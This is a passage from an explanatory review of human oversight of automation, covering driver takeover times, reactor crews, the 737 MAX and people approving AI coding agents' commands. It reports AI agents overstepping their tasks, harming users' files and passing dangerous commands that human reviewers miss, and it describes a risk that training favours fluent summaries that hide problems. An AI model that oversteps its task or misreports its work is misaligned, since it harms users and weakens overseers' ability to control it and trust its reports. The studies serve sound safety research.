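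Urgency had a large effect on takeover time. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, and the slowest average came from a study with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast people can act and partly on how fast they think they need to. An average takeover time, whether two seconds or 20, doesn't show how long drivers need to take over safely.

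*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a separate analysis of 51 studies, found the opposite for urgency, with urgent requests linked to takeover times about 37% longer. Zhang's finding is more convincing because it rests partly on comparisons within the same experiment, where little else differed. The 51-study analysis also found that faster takeovers went with harsher braking and steering and with moderately more crashes. People respond fastest when a crash is already close, so this doesn't mean that taking over faster causes crashes.

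Takeover times may differ in real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a magazine would take over.

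### Why the slowest drivers matter most

As with the control-room crews in the first section, some drivers can respond too slowly even when the average time is acceptable. Two groups of drivers could both average 2.7 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds in the first group and 2.6 in the second. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a ten-second budget would be too short for about 2 in 1,000 takeovers in the first group and about 22 in 1,000 in the second.

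The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages exclude participants who never reacted. They warn against using their results to choose a safe time budget, since accidents may come from extreme delays that a study of averages cannot capture.

Studies that report individual times show that some drivers take much longer than average to take over. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, described in Claims Journal (2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 British drivers, who read, ate, played phone games or did puzzles while a simulated car drove itself for two to four minutes. Average takeover times were about three to five seconds, but the slowest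 driver, who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4. Some who had been doing a puzzle stopped to put the cap back on their pen. Even with nothing else to do, a few people took as long as 15 seconds.

Some of these people were being careful, since the researchers had told them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Their times show how long unhurried drivers can take, but may exaggerate the delay in an obvious emergency.

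Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommended time budgets, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations typically allowed about six seconds beyond the measured takeover time, which averaged 2.65 seconds. That may still be too little, because eight of the 11 studies recommended at least the longest budget they had tried and so could not have detected a benefit from much more time. The reviewers also caution against very early requests, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm.

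### Hands on the wheel are not understanding

A driver can take hold of the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of taking over control, using 60 participants in a simulator. The most distracted group played Tetris on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over. The table shows when 90% of that group had completed each step, and how far a car travels in that time at 120 km/h.

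| Step | Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

In the opening example, a driver at this speed had 131 metres to start braking for a stationary lorry. Some of the Tetris players would have covered that distance before they looked at the road. They would have switched off the automation about 250 metres after the request, then driven for several more seconds without looking behind them.

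A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of understanding, because a driver who looks may still miss a motorcycle, and one who only needs to brake gently may not need the mirror at all. Manual drivers did not check the mirror at once either, and the distracted group was at most about five seconds behind them. Kuehn and colleagues also found that when a critical event came just after the request, the automated groups braked as promptly as the manual drivers. Distraction seems to have delayed people's understanding of the wider traffic more than their reaction to an obvious danger ahead.

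The British study found further signs of incomplete takeovers, in cases that would count as successful if judged by time alone. Participants rarely checked their mirrors, and between 10% and 17% of them, depending on the site, failed to adjust their speed to suit the roadworks or traffic. Of those who had been playing a game on a handheld phone, 88% at one site and 17% at the other began driving without fully putting it away.

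*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of partially automated cars. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

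Most of these drivers were not slow to react. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the automation disengaged. The result shows that a driver can regain control before the situation is safe. It does not show that the driver made things worse or that the automation would have done better, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance support should keep working after the handover, and Kuehn and colleagues had already made a similar recommendation.

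### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for motorways. When such a car reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. For a predictable limit, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before reaching the limit.

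The regulation also removes one source of delay. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the car must suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens as soon as it issues a takeover request. It can't do this for a handheld phone, the distraction that Zhang's team found led to the slowest takeovers.

The first version of the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. At that speed a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs another 35 metres to stop, or about 200 metres in total. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h. At the new limit the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, or about 520 metres in total. The car must therefore either detect a situation it cannot handle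 more than half a kilometre ahead or handle by itself whatever it meets within that distance.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but not all. Some of the British participants took longer, and Kuehn's simulated car sometimes had to stop because the driver hadn't responded in time. The design required by the regulation doesn't depend on every driver responding in time. If a driver is late, the car should stop rather than crash, although stopping in a motorway lane carries its own risk.

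A ten-second transition period offers less protection when the driver responds too early. A driver who seizes the wheel after three seconds ends the transition and loses the remaining seven. The car can check whether the driver is facing the road, but not whether the driver has understood what is on it.

### Credit for operators in reactors and chemical plants

Nuclear engineers assume that people need far longer. British and German regulators have long expected a reactor's automatic protection to handle about the first 30 minutes of a serious fault without operator action. When engineers do rely on operators, they have to estimate how likely the crew is to work out the problem in the time available.

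The best-known estimate is a *time-reliability curve* from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. It gives the chance that the control-room crew as a whole has still not correctly diagnosed the problem at a given time after alarms make it obvious that something is wrong. That chance falls as the crew has longer to think.

| Time since the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
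|---|---|
| 1 minute | certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a fault will damage a pump in 25 minutes and closing the right valves takes five. The crew has 20 minutes to diagnose the fault, so the curve gives a 1-in-100 chance of failure. If the valves are in another building and take 15 minutes to close, the crew has ten minutes for diagnosis and the chance of failure rises to 1 in 10. The curve covers only diagnosis, so these figures exclude mistakes in closing the valves. If a second fault follows soon after the first, the handbook assumes the crew needs ten more minutes to reach the same reliability.

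These numbers came mainly from expert judgement. Nobody had counted how often real crews failed, and checking a figure of 1 in 1,000 directly would require observing several thousand comparable emergencies. The handbook gives wide uncertainty ranges to reflect this. At 30 minutes, the true chance of failure could plausibly be ten times higher or lower, anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. At an hour, it could be 30 times higher or lower.

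The shape of the curve is also open to doubt because it implies that more time always helps. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling and left the leak open for more than two hours, until someone from the next shift had a nearby valve closed. One accident can't refute a probability, but a crew that has settled on a wrong diagnosis won't necessarily correct it, even with plenty of time. The NRC's newer method, described in the first section, handles this better because it estimates the chance of a mistake separately from the chance of running out of time.

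Chemical engineers generally claim less reliability for operators. In layer of protection analysis, a common way of adding up a plant's safeguards, they assume that an operator will fail to deal with an alarm about one time in ten. They give the operator that much credit only if the alarm is clear, the action is simple and there is enough time, often at least ten minutes. The rule is crude, but it stops engineers from claiming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 based on an untested curve.

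The difference between ten minutes for a reactor operator and ten seconds for a driver partly reflects their different tasks. Braking for a lorry is a practised response to something in plain view, whereas a reactor crew may have to work out which of many possible faults has occurred. The driver's task becomes more like the crew's when the car signals the driver to take over and the driver can't see the reason on the road.

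### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, showed the danger of a design that depends on a response time people can achieve only under simple conditions. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor showed the nose too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly.

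In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of this kind and counter it with the ordinary controls. It had also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

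Responding in ten seconds instead of four made a large difference because MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten. If the pilot then corrected the movement with the electric switches on the control column, MCAS could start again after five seconds.

The accident crews also had to deal with much more than the unwanted tail movement. The faulty sensor made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and made the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. These warnings began around take-off, before MCAS activated. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement without simulating the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots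 never faced the other alerts.

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. They brought the nose back up more than 20 times without cutting the power to the motor. A different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. That crew cut the power after MCAS had activated several times, and landed safely.

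The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had told airlines about the fault, and they cut power to the electric trim as instructed. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back with the hand wheel. The power apparently came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A response time measured from the first sign of trouble to the first correct action would not show that the conditions in which that action worked had largely passed.

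In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that pilots might see at once. It recommended the same review for other airliners whose safety assessments relied on pilots responding immediately. It also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that help crews identify which of many warnings points to the real problem.

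The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with changes to the software and pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never with more force than pilots can overcome with the control column. Pilots must train for the failure in a simulator. The following month, Congress told the FAA to require realistic assumptions about pilots' response times in safety assessments. Better training may help crews respond faster, but the software changes probably matter more because a single bad sensor no longer causes a problem that crews must correct quickly.

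### Rushed decisions with a machine's advice

People under time pressure might also save time by accepting a machine's advice, which helps if the advice is right and does harm if it is wrong. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think. With less time, they stop adjusting sooner.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation before answering, and some saw it only after giving a first answer. Others got no help or a mixture of all three conditions. The researchers counted following a wrong recommendation as overreliance.

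In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with a countdown in every other block. People changed their behaviour when they first met the countdown and largely kept the new behaviour after it was removed. Once someone has learned to hurry, a few minutes without a countdown may not undo the habit, which makes it hard to compare the same person with and without time pressure.

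The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 participants either a countdown throughout or none. People with a countdown overrelied more on advice that came before their own answer than on advice that came after it, and they answered faster when the advice came first. People without a countdown showed no such difference. Participants who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second.

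In two experiments on airport-style luggage screening, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, working alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came first, time pressure hurt performance just as much with the aid as without it. When people inspected the X-ray before seeing the advice, time pressure hurt only those working alone. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself, so if time pressure had made them rely much more on the reliable aid, their scores should have moved closer to the aid's. But time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

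Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tracked how people searched by having them uncover each image with a mouse. Those who had 5 seconds instead of 10 detected threats less well and uncovered less of the images that contained no threat. An automated aid that was right 85% of the time did not make up for the shorter time and lowered performance overall. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that time pressure worsened performance in a simulated medical search when people had no aid, but a highly reliable aid offset this effect. People who had both the aid and little time also searched less of the image, so they had less chance of noticing anything the aid had missed.

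Time pressure can even improve results when an automated aid is highly reliable. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, earlier research found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore such an aid and scored below it, while people in a hurry followed it and scored at least as well as the aid alone. Following the aid improved accuracy, but a person who adds nothing to the aid's score isn't acting as a check on it.

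In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their minds. Seeing the verdict improved overall accuracy at every viewing time, most of all at two seconds. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at every viewing time, and on average people with the system's help were still less accurate than the system alone.

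The system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the study provides little evidence of how rushing affects people's ability to catch errors. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. Time pressure also applied only to viewing the faces, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer once the faces had gone.

Relying more on the system after a short look can be sensible. Suppose a person's errors are unrelated to the system's. When someone who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the system, the system is right in about 57% of those cases. If a two-second look cuts that person's accuracy to 70%, the system is right in about 84% of disagreements, so deferring to it is usually the better choice. But someone who always defers catches none of the system's mistakes, and catching them is the reason for having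 a person there. Asking people for their own answer first helped in some of the other experiments, but it did not solve this problem in the face study, where everyone answered first.

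## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI coding agents make quick decisions about a machine's proposals all day. Besides writing software, a coding agent can read files, install packages and run shell commands (typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting it) on the user's computer. Some of these actions do harm that never shows in the finished code, so agents often ask the user for approval first. The user is then a gate, in the sense used earlier.

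### Permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user could allow the action, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval as they worked. A single user request, such as reorganising the login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

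The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The study covers 290 reports of agents harming files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval that the user had switched on and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, with some reports in both groups.

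Unlike a pilot, someone using a coding agent has a separate job to finish, and every approval prompt stops that work until they answer. Approving restarts it immediately. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

If reading an approval prompt properly takes 20 seconds and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the user spends about 56 hours reading for each dangerous prompt. If careful reading catches half of the dangerous prompts, it is worthwhile only when the harm would be worse than losing about 111 hours of work. Losing a customer database would easily be that harmful and losing a scratch file would not, but an agent may ask for approval in the same way in both cases.

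Approval fatigue tends to make people respond faster, unlike the alarm fatigue of hospital staff, which slows responses, because any delay in approving holds up their own work. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

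Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who had not (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they click through.

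### One dangerous command

Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions get past people, which surveys can't show, in an experiment it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

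The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Fatigue explains only a small part of this failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so they would still approve most of them after a break that restored them completely. The decline may also look steeper than it was for any one person, because people who click without reading get through prompts quickly and may have been more common among the testers who reached 50 prompts.

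Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automatic check, an AI model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. The check blocked 937 of them (89%). The company reported how often each caught what the other missed, and the whole table can be filled in from those figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
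| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers' mistakes had nothing to do with the check's, testers would have caught the usual 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed:

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16

They caught 6, and the other 110 got past both. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than one time in 100. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and software, perhaps because the damage depends on something that isn't visible in the command.

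Adding the human testers to the check as a second layer of defence raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the check's, the share would have risen to 90.5%. In daily use, automation complacency could make the gain even smaller.

The 13.6% figure needs some caution. The testers were not working in their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose project was at risk. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that the check would replace most prompts by default. Its comparison covers dangerous commands caught but not safe commands wrongly stopped, so software that blocked every command would score 100%.

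Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings, the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

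People can do far better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task needed.

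Yan described each action in plain language and used only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions overstepped the task, so people often had something to refuse, which encourages suspicion, as frequent targets do in a vigilance experiment. These actions were also milder than a dangerous command. Most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some of them may have welcomed. The two catch rates therefore measure different things, but together they suggest that the wording of requests and how often bad ones appear strongly affect the share of bad requests that people catch.

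In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven oversteps to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An automatic check that refers uncertain actions to the user still depends on the user's judgement.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the oversteps. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. It is unclear why they were more lenient than the people who were asked to approve every action. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the group may have differed from the others from the start.

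### Prompts and plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This difference suggests that people engage more with plans than with commands. The 97% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. The experiment with the swapped command is much better evidence of carelessness.

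A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, and it covers the questions users have the strongest views on. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an AI model classified the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Commands mostly involve decisions about how to do the work.

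Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because users also reject sound plans when they prefer another approach. Reading the plan also does not protect against a harmful command that isn't in it. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

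Because people take more interest in larger decisions, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Wu's survey weakly supports this, since developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. However, those developers may just be more careful people. Reviewing a batch afterwards also doesn't help when an action can't be undone.

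### Code that looks finished

Even when every action was harmless, the user still has to decide whether the result is right. The evidence on this decision is more detailed and less bleak than the evidence on approving single commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and one that passed the tests despite a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

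Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. One task asked for a program to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would immediately see that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect.

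The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. In 65 tasks, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but they examined something that the task's requirements made risky in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognised what it meant in 30, and fixed 26 of those. They fixed two more defects by other routes. Most of the failures therefore happened after people had started checking but before they recognised the defect. They often checked in ways that could not have revealed the problem, such as asking the agent to check its own work.

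Participants rarely realised that a defect had survived. In 34 of the 43 tasks where one did (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would reveal very little. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the extra time would have gone on the repair.

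An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a program that failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, a supervisor who has just caught an agent's mistake may lose that extra alertness after the agent succeeds once.

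Detection also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Professional programmers working on code they know might do better. But they would also have far more code to review, without a defect deliberately placed in every third task.

### Does supervising agents wear away skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people whose work is mostly thinking. When an agent does the work, its user gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing approaches and solving problems, the same skills needed to judge the agent's work.

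Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can use people's approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating a system. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details, which makes the next review harder. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop.

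The first part of the argument, that supervising agents requires skill, has good support. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, beginners in Python, the language of the tasks, fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. In Anthropic's study of expertise, 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble with an expert user ended in success backed by firm evidence, compared with 4% of those with a novice. That comparison is partly circular, because the AI model's expertise ratings took into account how precisely users directed the agent and whether they corrected it.

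Evidence that supervision erodes the skill is much weaker. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% happened within a session, too quickly for anyone to forget how to program, so it shows at most a loss of attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with agents and their success at fixing defects, though with 36 participants they could have missed a modest one. Their participants also improved in the second round, after seeing their first results, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim. They targeted their checks better but did not check more often. People can apparently learn to supervise better by doing it with feedback, at least over an afternoon.

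Mitchell and colleagues also rely on people's own accounts of their skills declining and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model's help. Neither shows whether those people would miss more errors a year later. A direct test would follow programmers for a year or more, some using agents and some not, and regularly measure how many planted errors each group caught. Until such a test is done, long-term loss of skill is a plausible worry with a good precedent in older kinds of automation.

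Some of their remedies make sense either way. People can regularly do the task without AI, take enforced breaks, or leave approval to a colleague who gains nothing from saying yes. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a real danger and an employer plants an error in one of every 200, reviewers will see 50 planted errors for each real danger. That should keep them looking, but some may mistake a real danger for another test.

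### Interrupting instead of approving

Many users no longer approve each action individually. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. Whether anyone still supervises the agent in these cases depends on what users do instead of approving each action.

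Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed, instead of approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

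The same figures can be read less encouragingly. Users with automatic approval can object only by interrupting, so some of the rise may be objections they would otherwise have made by refusing a prompt. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and may have worked this way from the start. And an uninterrupted turn looks the same in the data whether the user was following closely or had left the room. Dissanayake's team interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

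Interrupting seems better suited to the mistakes that users most often notice. In Wu's survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A wrong direction becomes clear over a series of actions, so someone following the work can see it more easily than someone judging each command separately, and usually while the mistake can still be fixed.

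An AI agent can complete a deletion in less than a second. A user who interrupts after seeing it on the screen is too late, however closely they were watching. Because interruption cannot prevent harm that is fast and irreversible, either the user has to decide beforehand or software has to block the action.

The agent can also involve the user by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often as tasks became more complex, and more often than people interrupted it. The agent asks such a question when it has detected some uncertainty, unlike a routine permission prompt. Like a robotaxi's requests for help, these questions don't prevent mistakes the software makes when it detects no uncertainty.

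A sensible compromise would be for agents to ask for approval only before irreversible actions and let users interrupt the rest. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, an AI model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about once in every 100 actions, and its user would have time to read the request properly. However, the agent would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a command like "python3 setup.py" doesn't show whether the script it runs will delete anything.

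## The power to override compared with actual monitoring

A user who has switched off an AI agent's permission prompts can still stop the agent at any moment. A driver can brake a partially automated car, and a judge can disregard the risk score that a program gives a defendant. This power to override guarantees only that an intervention would work if somebody made it, though companies and lawmakers often cite it when they say that a system is under human control.

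Suppose a supervisor has full authority over a machine and a stop button within reach. The supervisor is looking during 50% of its failures, notices 60% of those, decides correctly what to do about 80% of the ones noticed, and acts in time on 70% of the correct decisions. The share of failures caught is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

or about 17%. Five out of six failures get through, although the supervisor was free to press the button throughout. Even a perfect button would bring the total to just 24%, whereas getting the supervisor to look during 90% of failures would bring it to 30% with the old button.

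Monitoring also prevents few failures when the person watching cannot intervene quickly. Suppose another person looks during 95% of failures, notices 90% of those and correctly judges 95% of the ones noticed, but has to phone a colleague to stop the machine and so acts in time on only 10% of those judged correctly. That person prevents about 8% of failures, half as many as the inattentive supervisor. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had a similar problem when they could not turn the tail back by hand.

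Software that checks other software can have the same weakness. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, a problem was flagged but never fixed. Because the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often such warnings succeed.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively.

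| Condition | What the person needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | The person can't tell what state the system is in |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The person badly needs sleep, or the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
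| Fitting intentions | A genuine wish to reduce the risk | A recruiter must check for unfairness but also has to hire the top-scoring candidates |

The authority to override an automated system is only one of the things a person needs to monitor it effectively. An employer can weaken the others while leaving that authority intact. For example, staff who have to file a report every time they overrule a system may let a doubtful result stand.

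On this account, moral responsibility for an outcome also depends on causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an employer can't make a person responsible just by giving them the title of overseer. People's feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

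Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. A supervisor can meet all four conditions at the start of a shift and fail one by the third hour, so a single assessment when the system goes into service proves little. Self-control is the hardest condition to judge, because it is unclear whether someone who picks up a phone out of boredom lacks it or has chosen badly.

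### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes Vasquez's authority over the car and how she used it.

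Vasquez could take control immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She had completed three weeks of training and had travelled the route 73 times with the software driving. Investigators found no sign that fatigue or drugs had affected her.

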